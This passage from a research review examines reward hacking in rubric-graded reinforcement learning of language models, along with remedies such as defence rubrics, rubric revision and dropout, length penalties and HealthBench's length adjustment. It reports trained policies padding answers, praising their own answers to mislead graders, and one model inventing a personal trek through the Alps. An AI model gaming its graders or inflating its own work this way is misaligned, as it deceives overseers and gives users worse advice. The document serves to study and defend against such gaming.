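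The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. When the researchers followed each prompt through training, longer answers met more presence criteria (a correlation of 0.53) but no more absence criteria. Answers that met more presence criteria also contained more false claims because they made more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were false was no higher.

### How well omissions explain the result

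This evidence is correlational, as Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge. Many features of an answer change together during training, and any two that grow steadily will correlate. Each setting had only one training run, so repeating it with a different random seed could give somewhat different numbers. The omission test used only the 7-billion-parameter policy, because the larger policies were trained only with the weak grader.

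The graders without a rubric also had biases. Their instructions were to rate conciseness, pay special attention to factual correctness, and score an answer listing many items with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate one. The factual correctness score depended on the number of mistakes, with a 5 for one or two minor errors and a 3 for three or four. A long answer could therefore get a lower mark than a short one with the same proportion of false claims.

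These instructions are defensible because patients have good reason to care about the number of false claims in medical advice. But they amount to a short rubric that puts far more weight on brevity and accuracy than RubricHub's lists do. The 78.4% shows how three models weighed completeness against brevity and accuracy under these instructions. Doctors or patients, who were not asked, might weigh them differently.

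The effect was much weaker on HealthBench prompts, where the same trained policy's answers grew from 2,067 to 3,444 characters but their overall rating fell by only 0.24. The researchers link the smaller effect to HealthBench's more balanced criteria, 22.5% of which, by weight, check that something is absent. Those criteria can't explain the ratings, because the policy had trained on RubricHub's rubrics in both cases and the graders who gave the ratings saw no rubric. The difference in prompts is a more likely explanation.

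*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) addresses some of these weaknesses in a similar experiment with newer policies, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, and three seeds for each. Training raised the smaller policy's HealthBench score from 26.6 to 32.1. But on separate criteria that physicians had agreed on, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, its score fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger policy's score on those criteria fell to 29.5. For the message "My baby has a fever", the trained policy wrote more than 10,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria.

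Two models also compared answers from the trained and untrained 4B policies, without using a rubric. The table shows how often each model preferred the untrained policy, excluding ties and verdicts that changed when the order of the answers was reversed.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
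| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

The medical result held with both graders, but the scientific one depended on which grader was used. DeepSeek-V4-Pro evidently treated the extra completeness as worth the extra length, and GPT-5.6-luna did not. In dialogue and writing, both preferred the trained policy. Training on a rubric therefore doesn't always make answers worse, and two studies that each rely on a single grader without a rubric can reach opposite conclusions if their graders differ.

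In the same paper, the researchers edited the untrained policy's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how the rubric reward changed on a scale of 0 to 100. Naming one more item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase raised it. Recommending an unnecessary, high-risk test did not lower the reward, because no criterion forbade it. Since each edit changed one thing, these results are causal evidence that the rubric rewarded mere mentions and missed a dangerous addition.

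Omissions may not explain the whole loss, though. When the training grader read the same checklist as a whole and gave one score, the 4B policy scored 36.7 on the physicians' criteria instead of 26.0. That recovered 38% of the loss, and the answers were nearly as long. Some of the loss must therefore come from adding up separate points, which lets a policy make up for a missed diagnosis with several easy reminders.

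The paper also argues that length itself is not the cause. Lowering the length limit made the answers 42% shorter, but the score on the physicians' criteria rose only from 26.0 to 27.1. The shortened answers still averaged 6,800 characters, more than twice the untrained policy's 3,000, so the experiment doesn't show how the policy would have done at its original length.

Other training runs, like the one in *Autorubric*, have avoided the growth in length. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), the average answer to health questions shrank from 683 tokens to 425 after training on human-written rubrics, and to 364 with reusable criteria the researchers developed. The researchers caution that short answers can still contain other shortcuts.

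*Auto-Rubric* (2025), a different paper from *Autorubric*, started with the same model as Mahmoud and colleagues and used criteria that explicitly favoured clarity and conciseness. Adjusting for style raised the trained policy's win rate on Arena-Hard by 2.8 points, to 57.0%. Like the policy trained on checklists, this one learned from a fixed set of answer pairs instead of through GRPO, so the criteria and the training method may both have contributed to this result.

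### Planting a bias on purpose

Natural biases are hard to study because several usually act at once and nobody knows an answer's true quality. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this problem by adding a bias of their own. In their training environment, called CHERRL, one grader scores the answer against the rubric from 0 to 1, and another looks for a single irrelevant feature:

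$$\text{reward} = \text{rubric score} + 0.5 \times \text{bonus}$$

The bonus is 1 if the feature appears and 0 if it doesn't. An answer with a rubric score of 0.6 gets 1.1 if it contains the feature, which is more than a perfect answer gets without it. Because the environment records the rubric score and the bonus separately, the researchers can see when the policy starts to earn more of the bonus at the expense of its rubric score.

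The experiments tested four biases. The lexical bias rewarded particular wording, such as "empower" or "feel free", and the tone bias rewarded warm closing phrases. The format bias rewarded a rigid three-part structure, and the self-praise bias rewarded a statement that the answer was good or met the requirements. The policy was Qwen3-4B, trained on either HealthBench or VerInstruct, a set of instruction-following tasks.

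The policy exploited the planted bias in six of the eight combinations. It did not pick up the tone bias on VerInstruct or the format bias on HealthBench, perhaps because those features are rare in such answers. The table lists the six exploited combinations by onset, the step at which the bonus had clearly inflated the reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring answers. The last two columns compare the policy with one trained without the planted bias. The comparison uses HealthBench for the HealthBench policies and IFBench, another test of instruction-following, for the VerInstruct policies.

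| Training data and bias | Onset (step) | Score without bias | Score with bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 47.4 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench, lexical | 91 | 47.4 | 44.4 |
| VerInstruct, lexical | 116 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct, format | 301 | 33.3 | 27.3 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

Self-praise took the longest to appear and did the most damage. Both policies that learned it scored well below the untrained model, which scored 42.8 on HealthBench and 31.7 on IFBench. This damage could go unnoticed on a general chat benchmark. On Arena-Hard, the VerInstruct policy with self-praise scored 10.5, compared with 10.3 for the untrained model and 8.5 for the unbiased policy.

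Once exploitation began, it usually spread fast. On HealthBench, the share of answers with the favoured wording rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. The three-part format spread more slowly, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. The researchers think this is because the format is hard for a small model to produce. When they asked the untrained policy for each feature, it produced the wording every time, self-praise 95% of the time and the format only 66% of the time. A larger bonus made exploitation start earlier but hardly changed how quickly the format spread.

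Wang and colleagues also suggest that when exploitation begins depends on how the feature relates to success at the task. Early in training, answers with self-praise were less likely than others to succeed, while the features that spread early had little or no such disadvantage. Training on the task would therefore discourage self-praise at first and delay its discovery. The six runs fit this explanation fairly well, but their check with other bonus sizes does not. With a bonus of 0.3, the favoured wording on HealthBench was less strongly linked to success than the format on VerInstruct, yet the policy began exploiting the wording at step 133 and the format only at step 316. The timing may also depend on how easily the policy can produce the feature.

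CHERRL shows that a planted bias can cause a policy to change its answers and get worse at its task. It is weaker evidence of how strongly natural biases act, because the planted bonus is perfectly consistent and large, worth half of a perfect rubric score. CHERRL did not plant a bias towards length, so it can't show how quickly a policy would exploit one.

Self-praise can also appear when nobody has planted a reward for it, as it did after training with Rubric-ARM. *OPD Before RL* (2026) searched answers from ordinary rubric training for claims that they were correct or satisfied the rubric. When a model regraded those answers and was told not to give credit for such claims alone, their scores fell. The new grading also required supporting text for criteria about content, so part of the drop may come from stricter grading in general. Still, the result suggests that a policy can earn points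 by praising its own answers even when the rubric lists separate criteria.

### Detecting the onset from training logs

A developer doesn't normally know which bias a grader has, so Wang and colleagues tested whether an AI agent could tell from the training records alone when the policy began exploiting one. The agent saw the prompts, answers, rubrics and total rewards, but not how much of each reward came from the bonus. It compared answers from early and late in training, guessed what the shortcut was, and then searched for the step at which the policy started using it.

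The best version of the agent detected exploitation in all six runs, and its estimate of the onset was off by an average of 20 steps. Most of that error came from the format run, where it chose step 383 instead of 301. The format spread so gradually in that run that the researchers could place its onset anywhere between steps 301 and 443. In the other five runs, the agent was off by 4 to 16 steps.

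General-purpose coding agents also noticed the exploitation in every run but were less accurate about when it began. A simpler monitor that read a few answers from each of 16 training steps, one step at a time, missed the exploitation in three of the six runs, and showing it the rewards did not help. A single answer that ends with "feel free to ask" looks harmless, and the problem is visible only across many answers, when nearly all of them have started to end that way.

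The agent sometimes misidentified the bias. In the tone run on HealthBench, for example, it described the shortcut as padding with commentary. All six test runs contained exploitation, so the experiment doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about a run without it. False alarms matter because answers normally change in style as a policy improves, and a developer would have to decide which changes to worry about.

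## Changes to rubrics and training that were tested as remedies

To stop policies from gaining undeserved points, researchers have added missing criteria, refined rubrics that could not tell good answers from better ones, hidden some criteria at random, and penalised length. Most of these changes raised scores. Fewer studies confirmed the gain with a test that uses no rubric, and fewer still separated the effect of the change from that of the rest of the training run.

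### Criteria written against observed tricks

The simplest way to fix a rubric that lacks a criterion is to add the criterion after the policy exploits the gap. Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*, examined answers with unusually high rewards from early training runs and sorted the tricks they found. They then wrote a defence rubric for all later runs. Under it, an answer that opens by praising the user's question, or that includes praise of the answer itself, gets a reward of zero, whatever its other merits.

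A veto is a stronger penalty than a deduction because it removes all the benefit of a trick whenever the grader detects it. In the CHERRL experiments, self-praise earned half as much as a perfect rubric score, so a deduction of a few points would still have left a net gain.

Huang and colleagues report that the defence rubric prevented sudden jumps in reward and let them train for longer, but they give no figures comparing runs with and without it. Their finished model averaged 5.2 points more than the starting model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, on seven tests of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following. It lost 1.9 points on IFEval, 2.7 on GPQA-Diamond and 4.3 on LiveCodeBench, three tests that need no rubric. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the defence rubric, because the starting model had no rubric training.

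One of their examples shows how a new rubric can introduce a new omission. They wrote criteria for a plain narrative style that reward concrete physical details and an authentic voice. The starting model, when asked when it had felt most alive, replied that it doesn't have personal experiences. The trained model described the third day of its solo trek through the Swiss Alps. The researchers present this as a more human style, but the style rubric has no criterion for whether the story is true.

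In *AdvancedIF* (2025), He, Li and colleagues at Meta saw similar self-praise when they trained Llama 4 Maverick to follow complex instructions. The model added remarks such as "all instructions are followed", which misled the grader. The researchers added two criteria to every rubric. One requires a clean answer without oddities such as long self-evaluations, and the other requires a complete last sentence. They also trained the grader on experts' verdicts, which raised its agreement with people, measured by F1 score, from 0.515 to 0.728.

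After training, the policy met every criterion on 58.1% of the AdvancedIF benchmark's prompts, up from 51.4%. On IFEval, where software checks the answers, its score rose from 89.9 to 90.0, though it had little room to improve. The evidence for the two added criteria is a comparison of sample answers. Without those criteria, the policy tended to write overlong answers or praise itself.

The Meta team's reward was 1 if an answer met every criterion and 0 otherwise. An answer therefore can't make up for a missed criterion by meeting easier ones, and an extra sentence raises the reward only if the answer then meets every criterion. Training with a reward based on the share of criteria met gave a lower score, 53.6%, but the benchmark counts only perfect answers, which favours the all-or-nothing reward. The reported score for a mixture of the two rewards is 55.7%, but its three category scores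 average 52.8%, so the reported figure looks like an error.

### Rubrics revised during training

Waiting for a model to exploit a rubric and then writing new criteria by hand is slow. In *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025) had a model write new criteria at every training step. For each prompt, the current policy and an earlier version of it each write eight answers. Another model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the rubric doesn't cover. It turns these into weighted criteria, and a further step merges duplicates. About eight new criteria per prompt are then added to the human-written ones.

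A short proof motivates the method. Suppose that an answer's true quality is a weighted sum of criteria, only some of which are in the rubric. Let g be the training update, the direction and distance in which training moves the policy. Then:

$$\|g_{\text{true}} - g_{\text{rubric}}\| \;\le\; C \sum_{k\ \text{not in rubric}} |w_k|$$

C depends on the policy, not on the rubric, so adding a true criterion to the rubric lowers the limit on how far training can go wrong. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric is true and correctly weighted, and that the verdicts are correct, so it doesn't cover the addition of a bad criterion.

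In the paper's own example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives nine points for mentioning that limewater turns milky. One answer adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the paper cites this as a strength that a fixed rubric would miss. The claim is false, because sulfur dioxide also turns limewater milky. If a model turned it into a criterion, the rubric would reward every later answer to that prompt that repeated the error.

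Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with new criteria added to human-written rubrics. This improved results by up to 8% over training on the human-written rubrics alone, across several tests that included GPQA-Diamond, which has an answer key, and a fixed set of human-written rubrics with none of the new criteria. Gains on these tests are better evidence than a higher score on the revised rubrics would have been. Common themes in the new criteria were transparency, practicality, organization and reasoning. A criterion for good organization could reward headings as easily as clear thinking. The researchers also instructed o3-mini to use only positive weights, although they had criticized existing rubrics for including too little about faults.

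Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, changed both the rubric and the way the grader applies it. They first tested for verdict errors by taking 1,000 answers that had each received credit for a criterion during training and having GPT-5.5 delete the content that criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit to 82.0% of the edited answers, and GPT-5.4-mini to 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic remarks, the two graders gave credit to 93.1% and 95.0%, respectively. Some answers may not have deserved their original credit and so had no required content to delete, but the small difference for GPT-4o-mini suggests that its verdicts depended little on that content.

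In MetaRubric, the grader gives each criterion three scores from 0 to 1. They measure whether the answer satisfies the requirement, whether it contains the required content, and whether the evidence supports it. The lowest of the three becomes the criterion's score. A further score for relevance, coherence and concision can cut the rubric reward by up to half, which penalizes padding. For open-ended tasks, a small model also answers multiple-choice questions using only the policy's answer, which tests whether that answer contains the facts.

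At the end of each training stage, the method gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy fails most often. A model may also reword a criterion, for example from "considers the patient's location" to "asks for the patient's location". The method keeps the new wording only if it brings verdicts on other answers closer to a reference panel's verdicts, and if a separate review finds that the original requirement is intact.

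PubMedQA is a set of biomedical questions with an answer key, so answers can be checked without a rubric. The table compares MetaRubric with ordinary GRPO and with the best of three other training algorithms, none of which revises the rubric.

| Policy | GRPO | Best other algorithm | MetaRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 72.4% | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 70.0% | 76.6% | 76.8% |
| Gemma-e2b | 51.6% | 70.8% | 72.0% |

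MetaRubric's gains over GRPO are large, but Dr. GRPO, a variant of GRPO that removes a bias towards long answers, achieves most of them. For Qwen3-8B, MetaRubric's lead over Dr. GRPO is one question in 500. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench Hard, Qwen3-4B scored 10.56 with GRPO, 13.02 with MetaRubric and 13.28 with Dr. GRPO.

Fan and Yoon also trained a fresh copy of Qwen3-4B on the final revised rubrics. It scored 9.04 on HealthBench Hard, barely above the untrained model's 8.83 and below the 10.56 that GRPO achieved with the original rubrics. So the revisions had not produced a better rubric for general use. They suggest that each revision helped because it matched the mistakes the policy was making at the time. Each setting was run only once, so chance may also have contributed.

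### Rubrics attacked before training

Rubrics can also be revised before training starts. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one model writes an answer that meets every criterion but contains a serious defect. If a second model confirms the defect, a third rewrites the rubric to catch it, and the new version must give the bad answer a lower score. A reviewing model also checks that the new version keeps the valid criteria. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

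In one example, the question is about the capital of France, and the answer names Paris but places it in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the continent, but it would still miss a false founding date, because each repair covers only a defect that the attacker thought of.

Averaged over nine datasets, graders chose the better of two answers 77.1% of the time with the repaired rubrics and 70.1% with rubrics written straight from the prompt. Rubrics refined with the method from *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which looks for differences between strong answers, reached 74.0%. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer than the originals, averaging 4.66 criteria on JudgeBench, up from 4.36.

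The repair needed the attacker to write out the bad answers in full. When it only described possible defects, accuracy was 71.7%, hardly better than with no repair. Asking a model to criticise its own rubric is therefore a poor substitute for testing the rubric on an answer.

The researchers then trained three policies on each kind of rubric, using 2,000 prompts, and had GPT-4.1 compare the answers without a rubric. These are the win rates for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

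| Rubrics used in training | AlpacaEval | Length-adjusted | Arena-Hard | Style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 27.7% | 28.9% | 50.8% | 53.5% |
| Written from the prompt | 32.9% | 30.2% | 52.0% | 54.1% |
| *Chasing the Tail* | 40.0% | 31.9% | 56.7% | 55.0% |
| *Rubric Armor* | 39.6% | 33.6% | 56.7% | 56.6% |

The two refined kinds of rubric look equally good before the adjustments, but *Rubric Armor* does better after them. The paper concludes that its policies improved by completing the task properly, not by writing longer or more heavily formatted answers. That conclusion is too strong for this policy, because adjusting for length reduces its gain on AlpacaEval from 11.9 points to 4.7. It fits the smaller Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct much better, because that policy gained 8.7 points with or without the adjustment.

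### Telling excellent answers from good ones

A rubric can also fail when the best answers all meet every criterion. *Chasing the Tail*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, argues that grading mistakes among the highest-scoring answers do by far the most damage in training.

The argument starts from a standard result. If training maximises a reward r minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with β as the strength of the penalty, the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by a factor proportional to e^(r/β). High-scoring answers gain exponentially more than middling ones. Now rank the starting model's answers by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, and let the grader shuffle that ranking. If q(u) is the true quality of an answer to which the grader gives score u, the trained policy's average quality is:

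$$\frac{\int_0^1 q(u)\,e^{u/\beta}\,du}{\int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du}$$

With β = 0.1, an answer scored at 1.0 counts about 150 times as much as one scored at 0.5. A perfect grader then gives an average quality of 0.900. The average falls only to 0.898 if the grader ranks the worse half of the answers in reverse order, but to 0.595 if it reverses the better half instead.

This assumes that training reaches the ideal policy, which real runs only approximate. But it explains how a grader can agree well with experts on ordinary answers and still be a poor guide for training. The headache rubric gives full marks to any answer that meets its five positive criteria and avoids an unsafe dose, so it can't guide a policy that already does so.

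The proposed remedy compares strong answers to find what the rubric lacks. Several leading models write 16 answers to each prompt. GPT-4.1 takes the two that score highest under the current rubric, identifies how they differ, and adds or sharpens criteria to capture the difference. The process repeats with the new rubric. In an example about a patient with serious symptoms, the revised rubric separated two tied answers by requiring a mention of urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis.

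The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on different versions of the rubrics. They measured win rates against Qwen3-8B, a stronger model from the same family, with GPT-4.1 as the judge.

| Rubric | Health, win rate | HealthBench | Finance, win rate | PRBench finance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written from the prompt | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
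| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Refined with four pairs from various strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

Better comparison answers led to better policies, as the theory predicts. But the win rates are not independent evidence, because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the answers. The researchers deliberately used the same model for both so that differences in preferences between the rubric writer and the judge could not affect the results. HealthBench and PRBench are more independent because they use experts' criteria, but they are also rubrics and may reward the same extra detail.

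The refined rubrics were also still prone to error. When the researchers compared pairs of good answers, the original rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the most refined ones 47.9%. Ties counted as wrong, so rates below 50% don't mean the rubrics did worse than guessing, but many strong answers evidently remained tied or misordered. In longer training runs, scores with the original rubrics peaked early and then fell quickly. They also fell with the refined rubrics, but later.

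The kind of criteria that refinement adds may partly explain the extra length behind the AlpacaEval gains. In the health data, the most common change, at 16.7%, was to require an explicit statement or justification. Penalties and prohibitions made up 6.6% of changes, and comparing strong answers produced fewer of them than comparing weaker answers. Mahmoud and colleagues traced their policy's long, error-prone answers to rubrics with too few absence criteria, and refinement mostly adds presence criteria.

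### Hiding criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the rubric's wording alone and tries to make a grader's weaknesses harder to exploit. Some criteria, such as "well-organized", appear in the rubrics for many prompts. If the grader accepts a bulleted summary as proof of organization, the policy can earn those points every time. Yang and colleagues therefore left out a random part of each rubric at each training step:

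$$\tilde{R} = \frac{\sum_k m_k w_k s_k}{\sum_k m_k w_k}$$

Here w is a criterion's weight, s is 1 if the answer meets the criterion, and m is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if it doesn't. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same selected criteria, so their scores remain comparable. At least three criteria always count.

The headache rubric has five positive criteria. If one step keeps only the first three, the short answer scores 14/19, or 0.74, and the long one 13/19, or 0.68. If another step keeps only the last three, the short answer scores 4/11, or 0.36, and the long one 1.00. Over many steps the selections roughly average out to the full list, on which the long answer scores 0.76 and the short one 0.72. Dropout therefore makes the reward less steady, especially for an answer whose advantage depends on one heavily weighted criterion, but it doesn't correct an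 omission or change which answers score higher on average. The researchers offer this only as an intuition for why the method might work.

GPT-4o-mini (the "proxy" grader) again supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (the "gold" grader) regraded the answers. Both used full rubrics in the tests. The table gives average results for Qwen3-8B late in training, between steps 400 and 600. The gap is the proxy score minus the gold score.

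| Criteria hidden | Medicine, gold score | Medicine, gap | Science, gold score | Science, gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2% | 40.3 | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but didn't prevent it. In science, the gold score peaked at 67.5% without dropout and then fell 21.5 points. With dropout hiding half the criteria, it peaked at 69.8% and fell 16.4 points. Stopping the ordinary run at its peak would have produced a much better policy than using dropout and continuing to train, so dropout is most useful to a developer who can't tell when to stop.

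The medical gains are also within the variation between runs. The largest was for the 4-billion-parameter policy, whose gold score rose 3.0 points with dropout, from 23.2% to 26.2%. When the researchers repeated that dropout run, it scored 23.1%, so the gain disappeared. They did not repeat the dropout run for any other size or subject, so the scientific gains, which were larger, each come from a single run.

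Rubrics often state one requirement several times in different words. If three criteria repeat it and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden together only 12.5% of the time. A variant called Block Dropout hides similar criteria as a group, which raises the chance of hiding all three to 50%. It beat ordinary dropout in all six published comparisons, by 0.8 to 2.8 points. The largest lead again came from the medical 4-billion-parameter policy, but there Block Dropout would have trailed slightly if compared with the better of the two ordinary dropout runs.

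Hiding too many criteria was harmful, and with 60% hidden, the medical gold score was 0.5 points lower than with no dropout. A method that gave more weight to the criteria on which answers differed most lowered the score by 1.2 points, perhaps because the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

Unlike a panel of graders, which reduced self-preference on programming tasks, dropout needs no extra grader calls. But the gold score is still a rubric score, so this experiment can't show whether answers became shorter or less error-prone in ways that no criterion covers.

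### Charging for length

A direct penalty addresses length whatever its cause. Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, trained a model to answer questions about recordings and rewarded its reasoning with a rubric. They expected the rubric to encourage ever longer reasoning, so they added a term that falls as the reasoning grows:

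$$R = R_{\text{outcome}} + \gamma\,R_{\text{rubric}} + \delta\left(1 - \frac{\text{length}}{L}\right)$$

The outcome term depends on the final answer and its format, L is a reference length, and γ and δ set the influence of the other two terms. If γ and δ were equal and L were 1,000 tokens, another 100 tokens of reasoning would increase the reward only if they raised the rubric score by more than 0.1. The length penalty creates the same kind of trade-off as the penalty for false claims in the theory section, except that it penalizes true statements as well as false ones.

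Yu and colleagues report that the length of the reasoning stabilized rather than collapsing or growing indefinitely. Their trained model also beat other open models on three audio benchmarks, which score the final answer against a key, so the gain was measured independently of the rubric. But the rubrics also changed during training, so the gain can't be attributed to the length penalty alone.

The result may not carry over to medical advice. In the audio tasks, the penalty applied to the reasoning, and users lose little when shorter reasoning still reaches the right answer. In the headache example, the penalty would apply to the advice itself, and each word of the warning about a sudden, severe headache would be penalized as much as each word about the headache diary. MetaRubric's concision score avoids this in principle, because a grader can excuse useful detail, but it again relies on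 the grader's judgment, which a polished answer might sway.

A penalty also isn't always necessary, since answers became shorter in *Autorubric* with nothing in the rubric reward that charged for length as such.

### Who may change the rubric

Everyone can see what a fixed rubric rewards, and its scores mean the same thing at the start and end of training. However, the policy has thousands of attempts to find what the rubric misses. Revising the rubric can close those gaps, but it also restores some of the discretion that fixed criteria were meant to remove. In Uhlmann and Cohen's hiring experiments, participants who chose their criteria after seeing the applicants favoured men. A model that writes criteria after seeing the policy's answers could similarly favour long or confident ones, across thousands of prompts and without anyone reading the changes. In MetaRubric's run on HealthBench,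 45.2% of the physician-written criteria changed at least once.

Some methods limit this freedom. *AMARIS* (2026) keeps a fixed set of anchor criteria alongside an adaptive set that a model can rewrite. The model is instructed to keep the whole set small, keep the total reward within a limit, and avoid drastic changes while training is going well. Anchors protect the most important requirements, but a biased addition can still outweigh them if it carries enough points, so the limit on total reward matters too.

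Removing criteria needs as much care as adding them. The audio method discards any criterion that all the current answers meet, because it no longer helps rank them. If the discarded criterion was a safety warning, the policy no longer gets any reward for including it, and a length penalty then favors answers that leave it out.

*Rubric Armor* revises the rubric before training and then freezes it, so people can inspect the rubric that the policy will face. A frozen rubric can't be changed to address a trick that the attacker missed. Revising the rubric during training allows this, and the safest way to evaluate the revisions is with a separate set of rubrics that the revising model never touches, as Rezaei and colleagues did. Even those rubrics could share the revising model's bias toward longer answers. To check, researchers would need to grade padded and unpadded versions of the same answers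 with the rubric before and after revision, and none of these studies reports doing so.

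## What deployed benchmarks and developers' reports show

Most of the training experiments so far used small models. AI companies also apply rubrics to the widely used models they sell, and they publish some of the results in system cards, the reports on testing and safety that accompany a new model. But companies choose which results to disclose, and they rarely publish a comparison with an otherwise identical model trained without the rubric.

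### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in May 2025. According to *ClinConsensus*, 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for HealthBench's 5,000 conversations, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation.

*HealthBench* (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) sorts the benchmark's criteria under five headings: completeness (39%), accuracy (33%), context awareness (16%), communication (8%) and instruction following (4%). The communication criteria are the most likely to penalise an answer for being too long or badly organised, and completeness criteria outnumber them almost five to one.

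The results for KMed-31B, NAVER's medical model, show how little poor communication can lower a model's overall score. According to the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, training raised the model's score on HealthBench Hard from 22.95 to 41.87 when it answered without extended reasoning. Its completeness score rose from 21.41 to 45.79, while its communication score fell from 72.95 to 69.79.

A model, originally GPT-4.1, grades the answers on HealthBench. Arora and colleagues compared its verdicts with physicians' on 34 criteria that recur across many conversations. Its macro-F1 score was 0.71, and it did better than the average physician in five of the benchmark's seven themes. The comparison did not cover criteria written for a single conversation and, like the one on PRBench, it can't reveal a bias that the model and the human experts share. Self-preference is a further concern when OpenAI uses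 one of its models to grade another, since GPT-5 overrated its own HealthBench answers in experiments by Pombal and colleagues.

### The length adjustment

In April 2026, with OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the company began to report HealthBench scores adjusted for length. Its reasons were that longer answers have more chances to meet positive criteria, and that needlessly long ones are less useful to patients and clinicians. OpenAI accepts that a longer answer may be better if it adds valuable information, but warns that developers could also use length to raise scores without making a model more useful or safer. The adjustment is:

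$$\text{adjusted score} = \text{raw score} - p \times \frac{\text{length} - 2000}{500}$$

Scores run from 0 to 100, and length is the average number of characters in the final answer. An average of 2,000 characters leaves the score unchanged, and a lower average raises it. The penalty p is the number of points lost for every 500 extra characters. It is 2.99 for HealthBench, 3.92 for HealthBench Hard, 1.47 for HealthBench Professional (a newer set of 525 tasks from clinicians' conversations) and 0.20 for HealthBench Consensus, which keeps only criteria that several physicians agreed on.

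OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports a raw score of 64.1 on HealthBench Professional for GPT-5.6 Sol, with answers averaging 3,228 characters. The length adjustment deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000. The average answer is 1,228 characters over, so the deduction is 1.47 × 1,228/500 = 3.6 points, for an adjusted score of 60.5.

The table combines figures from that document with those for a later model in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

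| Model | HealthBench, raw | Length | Adjusted | Professional, raw | Length | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 63.1 | 2,904 | 57.7 | 51.0 | 3,616 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 64.2 | 4,222 | 50.9 | 48.0 | 4,863 | 39.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.7 | 2,645 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 3,400 | 45.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.7 | 2,275 | 54.0 | 51.9 | 3,308 | 48.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 58.4 | 2,313 | 56.5 | 57.2 | 3,818 | 51.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.6 | 1,764 | 57.0 | 64.1 | 3,228 | 60.5 |
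| GPT-6 Astra | 56.9 | 1,760 | 58.3 | 68.2 | 3,185 | 64.7 |

GPT-5.1 has the highest raw score on HealthBench and the lowest adjusted score. Going by raw scores, OpenAI's models got worse at HealthBench between GPT-5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, but they appear to have hardly changed when the scores are adjusted.

The adjustment can also remove the score difference between models that write fairly short answers. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), GPT-5.1 Instant scores 50.8 and GPT-5.3 Instant scores 47.9 before the adjustment, and both score 49.6 after it.

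The best evidence of progress in the table is a gain in raw score, which doesn't depend on the adjustment. On HealthBench Professional, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 6.9 raw points with answers that were 590 characters shorter, so extra length can't explain the gain.

OpenAI now recommends HealthBench Professional over the original HealthBench for evaluating leading models. The company considers the original close to its noise ceiling, where remaining differences are mostly random, and reports that gains on Professional better predict gains on its other internal tests. OpenAI's own models have also improved most on Professional. The recommendation may well be right, but outsiders can't check it against the unpublished tests. OpenAI still publishes scores on all four versions.

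### What the adjustment assumes

OpenAI estimated the length penalty by running several of its models at different verbosity settings and fitting a straight line to their scores against response length. This is better than comparing a wordy model with a terse one, because the same model writes both the long and the short answers. The slope estimates how many points a model gains, on average, from another 500 characters. After the penalty is subtracted, a typical extra paragraph leaves the score unchanged, but one that adds more points than average still raises it.

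The length penalties fit the earlier argument that extra sentences stop raising the score once an answer has met every criterion. Models score about 95 on HealthBench Consensus, so extra text can add very little and the penalty is only 0.20. On HealthBench Hard, where most of the points are still available, the penalty is almost 20 times as high.

Changing the 2,000-character reference length would shift every model's score by the same amount and leave the ranking unchanged, but changing the slope can alter the ranking.

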